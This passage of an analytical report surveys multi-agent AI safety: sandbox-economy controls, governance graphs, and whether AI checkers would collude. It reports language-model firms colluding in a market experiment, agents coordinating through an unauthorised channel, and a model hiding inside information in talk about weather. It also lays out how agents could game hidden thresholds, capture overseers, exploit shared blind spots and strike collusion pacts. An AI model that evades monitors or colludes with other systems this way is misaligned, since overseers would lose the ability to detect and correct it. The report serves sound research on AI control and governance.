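Whether a group did better than one agent depended on the type of task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning tasks in which each step depends on the last, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse. Errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately with nobody checking their results, compared with 4.4 under a coordinator. A formula based on these patterns correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases Kim and colleagues had held back for testing, although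 it explained only a little over a third of the variation in scores.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026) point out in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a message an agent writes from its information can't contain more about the answer than that information did. An agent that sees everything and uses it perfectly therefore gains nothing by splitting the work. In their tests on questions that require several linked facts, single agents matched or beat groups with the same reasoning budget, except when the budget was too small for any useful reasoning. But real models use long documents imperfectly, and groups can catch up when a single agent loses track of what it has read. Groups can also gain when their members start with different information, as agents with different owners usually do.

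Role names alone add little to performance. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave one small model the roles of planner, executor and critic and used a program to improve the instructions for each. The best instructions for the planner and the critic were blank. The team scored 76.9% on household tasks and the single agent scored 75.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A stronger model might benefit more from the roles.

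When developers can use more computing power, the main benefit of a group is speed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which four agents used about twice as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as one agent to reach the same result. Because they worked in parallel, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that ten times as many agents achieve as much as one agent with three to five times the tokens. The exponent of 0.6 in the earlier growth model gives a factor of about four, in the middle of that range. If the pattern continued, a thousand times as many agents would achieve as much as one agent with 27 to 125 times the tokens. Ord had hoped that the losses would be greater, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

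Naam is more doubtful in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He finds that extra agents solve many problems faster but do much less to make harder problems solvable, and that the benefit of adding agents may stop growing. In his introduction to the essay, the economist Noah Smith mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents. Measuring the swarm's contribution would require a comparison with a single agent using the same model and budget.

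### A leader made of many agents

Groups of agents need a great deal of computing power, which favours the developer with the most chips. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* reports that OpenAI and its partners had thousands of agents examine data from millions of mouse brain cells, with each agent studying the effects of disrupting one gene. The agents finished in 32 minutes what the researchers thought would take people months to a year. Experts who compared reports without knowing their source preferred the group's to a single agent's 75% of the time. With the largest workload, the single agent cited 11 scientific references and the group cited more than 700. The work divides neatly by gene, so one would expect a group to do well on it.

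A developer that came out of a local takeoff far ahead might therefore own thousands of agents that exchanged messages but looked from outside like one system. Other parties would have little power over it. The developer could still use multi-agent methods on its agents, such as giving them different permissions and having some check the work of others. It could also read every message and switch off all the hardware, advantages that no public market has.

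Some methods would work less well inside one company. Fines and deposits give little incentive to agents that have no wealth of their own, and copies of one model share its flaws. Keeping agents apart can also fail. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) gives the example of about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests that found an unauthorised channel in July 2026 and began to coordinate. Even if a developer controlled its agents perfectly, outsiders would have no protection from the developer.

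### Four layers of protection

For the patchwork case, Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a "sandbox economy", a market with four layers of protection and controlled connections to the internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure.

Market design comes first. Each agent, including any created by another agent, has an unforgeable identity tied to its owner's legal identity. A tamper-proof ledger records what agents do. An agent registers for a role, such as data analyst, and can use only the tools and data that the role requires. Before a high-stakes task, the agent puts up a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Contracts pay out automatically when a task is done, and an AI judge decides whether complicated work meets the terms.

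The design also uses prices to influence how agents behave. An agent that fills a shared database with summaries that are 95% redundant makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so the market charges it a high fee for adding them. A tiny tax on each transaction discourages agents from flooding others with offers. Careful agents are likely to be slower and more expensive than careless ones, so they could lose customers. Tomašev and colleagues want safety certificates that allow careful agents to charge more, though they concede that the risks of a complex task are hard to estimate in advance.

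The second layer sets minimum standards for each agent. An agent must resist manipulation, run in its own sandbox and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Stopping an agent also requires finding and stopping any work it has delegated to other agents. These are mostly familiar problems from single-agent safety, so the market depends on partial solutions to the problem it is meant to make easier.

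The third layer is monitoring, which includes real-time tracking of risks, independent human overseers, regular test attacks and tools for investigating failures afterwards. The fourth layer is law and regulation. When a group of agents causes harm, a court may be unable to tell which one was responsible. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable without identifying the employee at fault. Insurers could charge risky agents more or refuse to cover them, which would keep them out of the market.

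The plan depends on the layers failing mostly for different reasons. If each layer independently misses 10% of dangerous events, all four miss the same event 1 time in 10,000. But suppose that in 1% of events, an agent has a skill that gets it past every layer, such as breaking into computers. The combined failure rate is then about 1 in 100, and adding a fifth layer with the same weakness would barely change it.

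### Controls for sudden gains

Several parts of the plan address a rapid rise in what agents can do together.

| Control | What sets it off | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Nothing; they are always in place | Divide the market into smaller ones, with a slow, monitored gateway between them |
| Circuit breakers | A jump in transactions, one group hoarding resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast | Slow down particular agents or, at worst, pause all non-essential activity |
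| Dynamic capability caps | Agents taking over computing power, creating many new agents or suddenly succeeding at far more test tasks | Quarantine the agents and limit their resources |
| Core detection | A stable, tightly connected cluster of agents, especially one that is gaining resources and solving new problems | Alerts overseers to a possible emerging AGI |
| Anti-monopoly measures | One agent, owner, orchestrator or group gaining an outsized share of power or computing | Prompt inspections and taxes |

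In an emergency, the market's operators could also disable whole classes of tools, including any that let agents modify themselves.

Compartments don't depend on anyone noticing a problem first. An agent that can run code but can't reach private data has to request the data through the gateway, however capable it becomes. The other controls depend on timing. Suppose a cap takes effect when one group holds 20% of the computing power in the sandbox, and a group with 1% starts doubling its share every month. It would reach the cap after a little over four months and, if nothing stopped it, hold half of the total about six weeks later. If it doubled its share every day, it would go from 20% to half in about 32 hours.

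Overseers who need a week to investigate would be too late in the faster case, so the quarantine has to start automatically. Tomašev and colleagues want a halted market to stay halted until someone has worked out what happened. A slow investigation would then be expensive, but it wouldn't give the agents more time to grow, provided they couldn't lift the halt themselves.

Agents may also learn where the thresholds are and stay just below them, for instance by spreading a burst of transactions over a longer period. The plan therefore keeps some thresholds hidden and changes them occasionally, much as auditors make spot checks unpredictable. An owner with many cheap agents could still sacrifice a few to find out what triggers a response.

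Core detection treats the market as a network in which each agent is a point and each exchange is a line. A group that is turning into a single, more capable whole should show up as a dense and lasting cluster, but so would an ordinary project team. If one cluster in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 99% of dangerous clusters but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, overseers would get about a hundred false alarms for each real one. Agents can also split, copy themselves or act through intermediaries, so Tomašev and colleagues expect that methods developed for human social networks will need adapting.

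The anti-monopoly measures count the holdings of all an owner's agents together, which closes the easiest loophole, where a company runs a thousand agents that each stay below the limit. But the measures can count only what is visible inside the sandbox, so a company with a small presence in the market and a huge data centre outside it would stay below the limit.

### Institutional AI

Tomašev and colleagues say many of their mechanisms still need to be developed. In January 2026, Pierucci and colleagues responded with Institutional AI, a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run. The design centres on a governance graph, a chart of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. Arrows between the standings specify what evidence moves an agent from one to another, what penalty applies and how long it lasts.

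A public file called the manifest contains the graph and the rules. A program called the Oracle checks the agents' visible behaviour for violations and opens a case when it finds evidence. A second program, the Controller, then moves the agent along one of the graph's arrows, imposes the penalty and records what it did in a log that allows additions but no changes. Some arrows lead back to good standing, so agents have a reason to reform.

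The design uses a distinction from the study of human institutions between norms, which tell someone what to do in certain circumstances, and rules, which also set a penalty for not doing it. Pierucci and colleagues think that training and written instructions give AI systems only norms, which a capable agent may ignore when they obstruct its goals, so the design uses the graph to add penalties.

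The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and requires about three settings, but it punishes a small pricing anomaly the same way as a cartel. A graph with four standings can better match the response to the offence, but it has at least eighteen settings to get right.

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that a graph is easier to verify than the agents themselves. Two agents that behave well separately may collude when they meet, so anyone checking the agents would have to check every pair, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 agents and almost 50 million for 10,000. Designers have to verify the graph only once, and the work of monitoring then grows in proportion to the number of agents. But the original check is reliable only while the agents' abilities stay roughly the same. Designers must verify, among other things, that the penalties exceed anything an agent could gain by cheating,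 and this can stop being true when a single agent improves. In a fast takeoff, they might have to verify the graph again every few weeks.

In a companion experiment, Pierucci and colleagues tested the design on a market with two firms, each run by a language model. In every round, the firms chose how much of each of two goods to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the recent history of the market and kept notes. Lin and colleagues showed in 2024 that models in this situation tend to divide the market, with each firm taking over one good.

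The numbers from that earlier experiment show why. Each firm could make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and the price of each good was 100 minus half the quantity of it the two firms produced. If the firms compete in both goods, the price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm leaves the good that costs it 50 to the other, it can charge 70 and earn 1,800.

The new experiment compared three conditions. The firms had no rules in the first, a written ban on collusion in their instructions in the second, and rules enforced by an Oracle and a Controller in the third. Each condition had 90 runs, divided among three models and the three possible pairings of them. The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measured how far the firms specialised and how concentrated the market became, compared with normal competition.

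| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and when both firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, they colluded more with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion for every model and pairing. The threat of punishment was rarely enough by itself, as the Controller had to act in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

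Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, depending on its record. In the example, dividing the market gains a firm 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so collusion stops paying if the Oracle catches it at least 56% of the time. With a 100% fine, catching it 20% of the time is enough. (This treats each round separately and ignores suspensions.) Since the fines are a share of profit, they grow as a firm earns more, but even a 100% fine can't take more than the firm earned in that round. If a more capable firm found a scheme that paid ten times as much as honest trade, the Oracle would have to catch it at least 90% of the time.

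The effect is large, but the measure of success favours the institution, because the collusion score consists of specialisation and concentration, the same two things the Oracle looked for. Firms could have lowered their scores by avoiding the patterns that led to fines while finding another way to keep prices high. Profits also fell, which suggests that this doesn't fully explain the lower scores, although the fines caused part of the fall. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market of two firms without contracts or direct communication is very simple. The models were also of roughly similar ability, and none had a way to attack the Oracle.

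The two designs differ in how much they keep secret. The manifest is public so agents know what to expect and outsiders can check that the Controller followed the rules. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide some thresholds because agents that know them can exploit them. Publishing the penalties but keeping the details of detection secret might keep most of the benefits of both designs, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the Oracle was treating everyone equally.

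### Institutions for agents that can be copied

Both designs take ideas from human markets and courts. Törnberg derives seven principles for AI institutions from social science research on how people cooperate and produce reliable knowledge. The examples come from science, where AI agents already write and review papers.

| Principle | Example from science done by AI agents |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators earn credits for reviewing papers and spend them to submit their own |
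| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their powers only if they do the job well, and authors can appeal |
| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers decide whether a result is sound, and others decide how much attention it deserves |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and commit to a view before seeing the others' |
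| Criticism leads to correction | Journals reward replication and treat publication as provisional |
| People set the direction | Humans choose the goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods |
| Institutions learn | Operators test different rules and revise them |

Törnberg warns that the principles behind human institutions may not work for AI agents, because those institutions rely on people who keep one identity and care about their reputation. An agent's operator can copy it, replace it or change how it behaves overnight. Suspending an agent for a month is no punishment if its owner can start an identical one, so Törnberg would hold the human or company behind it responsible. Human institutions also rely on work taking effort. Journals could depend on volunteer reviewers partly because writing a paper took a person months, whereas agents can produce papers much faster than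 anyone can check them.

The principles can also backfire. A credit system may produce many superficial reviews, and openness helps agents coordinate as well as helping people watch them. Törnberg therefore treats the principles as hypotheses and proposes testing them by giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. Such tests are much easier with agents than with human societies, which never differ in only one rule. The experiments would measure what a group achieves separately from whether it stays within its limits, because a rule might improve one and damage the other. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents that applies several of the principles.

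Agents sometimes create institutions without a designer. The Russian-language article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories that shared a publishing platform from August to November 2026. They produced 936 studies, publicly withdrew mistaken claims and developed their own standards, which gave negative results the same weight as positive ones. One laboratory started a journal in which agents were the authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers reran the experiments and found errors that reading the papers alone would have missed.

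Two AI judges rated the agents' papers higher than comparable human papers for experimental rigour (9.02 to 7.00 out of 10) and slightly lower for novelty (7.05 to 7.45). By Törnberg's own standard of independence, AI models are not ideal judges of AI papers. The agents also had little reason to cheat, since people chose the general topics and set the budgets, and no agent stood to gain control of anything valuable. The case shows that agents can develop sensible norms, but it provides no evidence that those norms would hold for an agent that had become more capable than the others.

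### Leaks, slow reviewers and captured controls

A sandbox is useful only if the work done in it affects the world outside, but every channel that lets useful work out could also let out a dangerous capability. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. A completely isolated market would be safer, but few people would pay to use it. They propose to define and monitor every channel, and to start with narrow markets that are easy to control. This is a sensible way to learn if there are years to do it in. They also note that a network of agents might hire people for specialised or physical tasks, and a firewall would not stop those people from carrying out instructions whose purpose they didn't understand.

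The plan requires a person to approve important actions before they take effect outside the sandbox. Suppose a thousand reviewers can each check a hundred actions a day, which is just enough at first. If the number of actions doubles every month, then after a year the reviewers can check only about one in 4,000. The market's operators could preserve the protection by making every action wait its turn, but then the market could never grow faster than its staff of reviewers, and customers would be tempted to move to one with looser rules.

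Tomašev and colleagues concede that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. They propose adding automated overseers that can react as fast as the agents, possibly including weaker AI systems that supervise stronger ones. They say this needs more research. They also warn that if connecting agents becomes very cheap, the agent economy could grow faster than anyone can build safety infrastructure for it.

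Capture is a danger even when capability gain is slow. Many parties trade in these markets, but a few central components determine who may take part, what the ledger records and when trading stops. Whoever controls those components could switch off the protections or use them against competitors. Tomašev and colleagues say that either powerful people or the patchwork AGI itself could capture the system. They call for accountable and incorruptible governors, but this describes what the system needs more than how to get it.

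The other designs offer partial remedies. In Pierucci and colleagues' system, outsiders can compare the log with the public manifest to see whether the Controller broke its own rules. This exposes abuse after it happens, and helps only if somebody still has the power to respond. Törnberg recommends independent appeals, but accepts that the appeal body may share the biases of those it reviews. Operators could also let any one of several overseers pause the market and require most of them to agree before it restarts. An agent that wanted to keep trading would then have to capture most of the overseers, although capturing one would be enough to shut its competitors down.

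These weaknesses become more serious when one agent becomes far stronger than the rest. A market of similar agents can tolerate some leaks and some corrupt officials, because the other agents limit the damage. The stronger agent needs to find only one leak or one corrupt official to escape. It also gains more from escaping, because it can do more once free.

### Gains inside a laboratory

All these controls monitor agents that trade. A sudden improvement in a developer's internal research system involves no transaction, so it would not trip a circuit breaker or appear as a cluster in the network. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that a capability gain could well begin this way.

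Entry checks might reveal that a new system was far more capable than others in the market, because agents would need certificates of robustness and would have to disclose their capabilities before they could trade. Dynamic caps could then limit what the system did inside the sandbox. But the developer could enter only a weaker version, or stay out altogether if it gained more from its own research.

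Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on patchworks of AI agents because these may emerge with nobody in charge. A single institution that deliberately builds an AGI, they argue, can in principle test it, improve its alignment and add safeguards before releasing it. They consider research on multi-agent alignment crucial whether a patchwork or a single AGI comes first, and say their framework could also help to manage several AGIs or a rapid transition to superintelligence across a network.

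The argument about testing assumes that the developer notices the gain and pauses to act on it. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already passed one of its own thresholds for faster research without recognising it. A developer under pressure from rivals might also use the new system for research before finishing the tests. Outsiders could not use the market's rules to prevent this, because the rules apply only to those who enter the market.

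Institutional rules could apply inside a laboratory if the developer adopted them for its own agents. For training, Pierucci and colleagues suggest letting agents interact under a governance graph, collecting examples of good behaviour and training new models to imitate them. They have not tested this, and it would require trusting what a model has learned, which their design was supposed to make unnecessary. The developer could also run the graph internally, with an Oracle watching its research agents and a Controller able to suspend them. The developer would then own the Oracle, the Controller and the agents. For the rules to bind the developer as well, someone outside it would need access to the log and the authority to stop the work.

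## Whether advanced AI systems would check one another or collude

An Oracle that watches research agents is itself an AI system, and so are the judges and overseers in most of the markets and institutions described so far. They protect people only if they report what they find. If a checker gains more by helping the system it checks than by reporting on it, the two may collude, cooperating in secret or against the wishes of the people who set them to compete. Researchers disagree about how likely this is, largely because they are considering systems of very different ability.

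### The case for mutual checks

Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, treats civilisation as a superintelligence that people already live with. People and institutions together solve problems that none could solve alone, and because most of their dealings are voluntary, everyone involved usually ends up better off. The chapter proposes bringing AI systems into this arrangement instead of building one supremely powerful AI and trying to give it the right values. Each system's goals matter much less if it can achieve them only by trading with others.

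The chapter's model is the US Constitution, which separates powers and gives each official only the powers the job requires. Its designers accepted slower government because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than about getting the best possible government. A later essay, *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, summarises the proposal as strong computer security and digital versions of human checks and balances.

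The argument depends on the participants' relative size. A small participant has good reason to defend rules that let it use everyone else's work, but Foresight Institute concedes that participants can no longer be expected to deal voluntarily once one is nearly as big as the rest of the world. Even the prospect of such dominance is dangerous, because if several nuclear powers believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival's AI will soon be able to take over, each has a reason to attack first.

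The chapter also describes an experiment by de Witt and colleagues that shows how hard AI systems may be to supervise. They gave an AI financial adviser damaging inside information about Microsoft, told it not to disclose the information, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When someone asked about Microsoft shares, the adviser mentioned clouds on the horizon. A person would have learned little, but a second AI worked out the hidden meaning and changed its investment advice.

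### Drexler's conditions against collusion

*Gaming the Future* offers little advice on preventing such cooperation. Section 20 of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the source of Comprehensive AI Services, offers much more. It concerns "oracles", meaning systems that only answer questions. Drexler assumes that developers can build oracles with superhuman skill and control what information each one receives, but he doesn't assume that the oracles are honest.

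Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. He added the condition about communication when he updated the argument in 2022 and kept it in a 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one defector | The plot still works | The plot fails |
| Backgrounds and aims | Similar | Different, or directly opposed |
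| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Only through a few fixed channels |
| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to all | Made once, and mostly hidden |
| Knowledge of the situation | Everyone knows all of the above | Systems lack much of it |

A company that wants a design for a chemical plant could have three AI systems with different training each propose one and five others look for dangers. A proposer could hide a flaw only if all five critics missed it or kept quiet. The company would start each system on each task with no memory of earlier ones. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players need a record of past rounds to reward a partner for its loyalty or punish it for talking. Each system would also receive only the information its task required, so a proposer might not know who would check its work.

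Drexler thinks developers would often make these choices anyway, since competing proposals and varied critics give better answers. He also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems, even when almost isolated, infer that others like them exist and decide to act together. He argues that systems that intelligent would also infer that very different systems exist, including some designed to catch them, and would see that colluding was risky.

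*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* extends the idea to large projects. Some AI systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems with them, and people use this advice to choose a plan. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and separate monitors report on budgets and milestones. The organisation could achieve superhuman results, although no single system in it would have both the plan and the means to carry it out.

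### Agreements that leave people out

Yudkowsky rejects the idea of relying on advanced AI systems to check one another in two points of his essay *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In point 34, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity, and expects them to cooperate with one another and not with people. He argues that to join an agreement between superintelligences, a party must be able to judge whether the others will keep it, and people can't reason reliably about the code of a superintelligence.

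Point 35 of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" describes how AI systems set against each other could collude. One AI designs molecular machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the designs. The designer doesn't know what the checker wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets a harmful design through. If the checker can verify this commitment, it does better by approving the design than by reporting it. Alternatively, the designer could hide the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. A sufficiently capable checker would see that the new system would divide the universe between the two AIs, but people would not recognise this.

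Yudkowsky's claim is about systems that can reason about each other's code, and he excludes human-level AI from the first version of his example. Checks between AI systems might therefore work well for years and then fail once the systems passed some level of ability, with little warning for overseers who had come to rely on them.

### Cooperation between programs that read each other

The idea that code can support an agreement comes from game theory. In 2004 Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program can read the other's code before deciding whether to cooperate or defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates his definition of a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

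The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. The table gives one player's payoff in a single round, with the same numbers as in the earlier dilemma.

| This player's program | Against the copy test | Against "always cooperate" | Against "always defect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy test | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
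| Always defect | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If both players submit the copy test, each gets 3. A player who switches to any other program makes the opponent defect and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore stable even in a game played only once, without reputation or outside enforcement. But it isn't guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. The players still need some reason to expect the better outcome.

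The copy test is also very fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies' AI systems would never have identical code, so they would fail the test.

Later programs respond to the opponent's behaviour instead. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe one that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. When two copies of this program play each other, each may simulate the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one cooperates outright, after about a hundred levels on average. Every level above then copies that move, so both players cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 from this opponent one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise.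 Its average is 1.04, much worse than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

Another kind of program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement. If the statement that both programs cooperate were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By the theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both programs cooperate. Critch extended this reasoning to programs with limited computing power. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating and proving programs also cooperate with each other. Collusion between AI systems would therefore not require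 them to have the same code, or even the same method of deciding when to cooperate.

Cooperation based on reading each other's code would require each system to see the code that the other will really run, since a dishonest system could display harmless code and run something else. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) assumes that each side can fully see the other's true procedures, and even then the outcomes are often hard to predict. Each system must also be able to simulate the other or prove facts about it. Each must be unable to change its program after the other has read it, and both need to know roughly what each outcome is worth to the other.

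Present AI systems meet few of these conditions. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, and nobody can prove much about what it will do by reading them. Simulating another system requires less understanding of it, but the simulator would need a copy of the other system's weights, enough chips to run it, and confidence that the copy matched the system it was dealing with. Developers can withhold all of this. Conitzer and Oesterheld also note that the theory is about the choices of the people who submit the programs. It doesn't explain how a learning system would discover such a program for itself.

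Openness between AI systems therefore has a drawback. *Gaming the Future* recommends open-source assistants for ordinary contracts, because a contractor can then check that the client's assistant will pay when she delivers her work. Foresight Institute warns that the same ability to make binding commitments might let AI systems cooperate with one another more effectively than people can.

Copies of one model may not need to read anything to cooperate. Suppose an AI plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it scores 5 and the other 0. The AI thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability *r*. If it treats its own choice as evidence of the copy's, it expects 3*r* from cooperating and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) from defecting, so it cooperates if *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. If it considers only what its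 choice will cause, it always defects, because its choice has no effect on the copy. Philosophers have long disputed which way of reasoning is right, and Conitzer and Oesterheld report that simple learning programs can behave in either way depending on how they are trained. A developer who uses a model to check its own copies should find out which way that model reasons.

### Whether rival systems would side with people

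Drexler and Yudkowsky argued about collusion in 2022, after Drexler posted an updated version of section 20 on a forum for alignment researchers. Yudkowsky replied that if twenty systems much cleverer than people can all do better by cooperating than by betraying one another, people should not expect to trick them into betrayal. Drexler answered that this did not address his proposal. He was disputing the claim that advanced systems will always collude, which a single arrangement without collusion would refute. He thought anyone who wanted to dismiss a whole class of safety methods should offer something close to a theorem.

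Yudkowsky agreed that there would be no proof that superintelligences always collude, since some possible set of twenty must include one that would betray the others. He was concerned with the much smaller range of systems that developers could produce with present training methods. Drexler's argument is logically stronger, but a developer choosing a safety method needs to know how likely collusion is in the systems it can build, and neither he nor Yudkowsky had an estimate.

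Yudkowsky and Drexler disagreed less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepted that developers might keep relatively weak AI systems from cooperating, but asked how those systems would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker systems for engineering, strategic planning and simulated attacks, to build strong defences before any dangerous system appeared. A stronger system would then lack the resources to carry out whatever plans it made.

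The disagreement is partly about time. If dangerous systems arrive six months after useful ones, people have six months to design, build and install defences around the world, and much of that work is physical. With ten years, Drexler's plan would be far more plausible. Yudkowsky also thought a group of AI systems trained to detect one another's deceptions was a bad place to start, because those systems would constantly be thinking about deception. He preferred one AI that thought only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that would go off if it began to think about minds.

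Other participants questioned whether Drexler's conditions were practical. Leading language models learn from much of the same text, so they may be less diverse than they look, and systems that work over the internet have many ways to communicate. Drexler proposed counting all copies of a model as one source of information. He also suggested denying systems a shared clock, so that they couldn't coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerunning saved versions of a system in altered situations to see whether its answers changed.

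Systems with conflicting goals can still have interests in common. Two systems are complete enemies only if every gain for one is an equal loss for the other. The paperclip and staple systems would both rather have half the universe than have people switch them off, so they have a strong common interest.

What people would have to offer to break up such an alliance depends on how likely its plot is to succeed. Suppose a plot by two systems succeeds with probability *s* and gives each half of everything, while failure leaves both with nothing. People promise a share *w* to any system that reports the plot. A system that is sure of its partner stays silent if *s*/2 is greater than *w*.

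If the plot has a 50% chance of success, the reward for reporting it must exceed a quarter of everything. But if the system thinks there is a 60% chance that its partner will report the plot first, silence is worth only 10%. People can therefore make collusion much less attractive by making each system unsure of the others, which is the purpose of Drexler's conditions. However, a gain in capability raises the plot's chance of success, and it may also make the systems better at predicting each other. With a 90% chance of success and a reliable partner, the reward would have to exceed 45%. The system would also have to believe that people would deliver the reward they promised.

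One participant in the 2022 exchange expected at least some AI systems to care about people to some degree. The participant argued that these systems would have more in common with one another than hostile systems would, and might form the stronger coalition. Yudkowsky replied that cooperation depends on being able to predict one's partners, not on sharing their values. He argued that the other systems could model one another's reasoning in detail, and people could not.

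The same thing can happen when no one reads anyone's code. Rival colonial powers often hated each other more than the people whose land they wanted, and still divided that land between them. A local leader who tried to play one power off against the other might meet each a few times a year, while the powers' diplomats talked constantly. Each conversation between the diplomats was another chance to find a deal that both powers preferred to the leader's offer. AI systems that exchanged thousands of messages in the time a person took to read one would have a similar advantage.

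Peter McCluskey takes a position between the two sides in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). He expects AI systems to cooperate better with one another than with people, partly because they could negotiate within seconds and exchange ideas in a richer form than words. He compares people's position to that of cats, which have been remarkably successful at getting people to feed them and pay for their medical care. But people have also agreed, in a discussion cats can't take part in, that cats should be neutered.

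McCluskey doubts, though, that AI systems would reach perfect agreements soon. Their values may not fit into a formula they could merge, and one system may suspect another of lying about the code it runs. Evolution selected people heavily for understanding one another, whereas developers mostly train AI for other skills. He therefore expects a period in which AI systems are roughly as capable as people but not especially good at conspiring, though he can't say how long it would last.

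He thinks that developers could meet Drexler's conditions without too much sacrifice, but that ordinary developers won't do so unless many people worry about collusion. He gives the plan a 50% chance of providing enough time for people to find a more stable solution with the help of superintelligent advice. He also observes that Foresight Institute and Yudkowsky fear different kinds of inequality. Foresight Institute worries about differences in power like those among people, while Yudkowsky worries about differences like the one between people and chimpanzees, who would gain little from a better balance of power among humans.

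### What independence is worth

Even without collusion, a group of honest critics may all miss the same flaw. Suppose each critic has a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw in a proposal. If ten critics work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the group catches it about 97% of the time. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all ten share. They can then catch it only in the other 60% of cases, so the group's chance of catching it falls to 0.6 × 97%, or about 58%.

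| Number of critics | Independent critics catch the flaw | Critics with a 40% chance of a shared blind spot catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 18% |
| 3 | 66% | 39% |
| 10 | 97% | 58% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 60% |

Three independent critics do better than a hundred that may share a blind spot. The second column of results starts lower because the possible blind spot reduces each critic's success rate, but this isn't the main reason for the difference. Even if each critic did well enough when the blind spot is absent to keep its overall success rate at 30%, ten of them would catch the flaw only 60% of the time.

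Törnberg warns that seemingly independent agents may share training data and errors, which makes their agreement weak evidence. McCluskey makes the same point about values. If a huge number of AI systems had equal bargaining power and each made its own random mistakes about what people want, the mistakes might cancel out, but he considers it wildly optimistic to expect them to be mostly unrelated.

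These figures also rest on the assumption that the flaw is accidental. A proposer that wanted to deceive its critics would look for flaws they were likely to miss, and if it found one in their shared blind spot, they would have almost no chance of catching it. A proposer that gets better at predicting its critics can therefore get flawed work past them without persuading any of them to collude. Keeping secret which critics will check the work makes this harder, provided that different critics miss different flaws.

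Letting a single critic stop a proposal also stops many sound ones. If each of ten independent critics wrongly objects to 2% of sound proposals, about 18% of sound proposals will be stopped. Requiring two objections reduces this to 1.6%, but the critics then catch only 85% of flawed proposals instead of 97%, and a deceptive proposer needs one fewer critic on its side. Developers in a hurry would be tempted to require more objections.

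### Language models in markets

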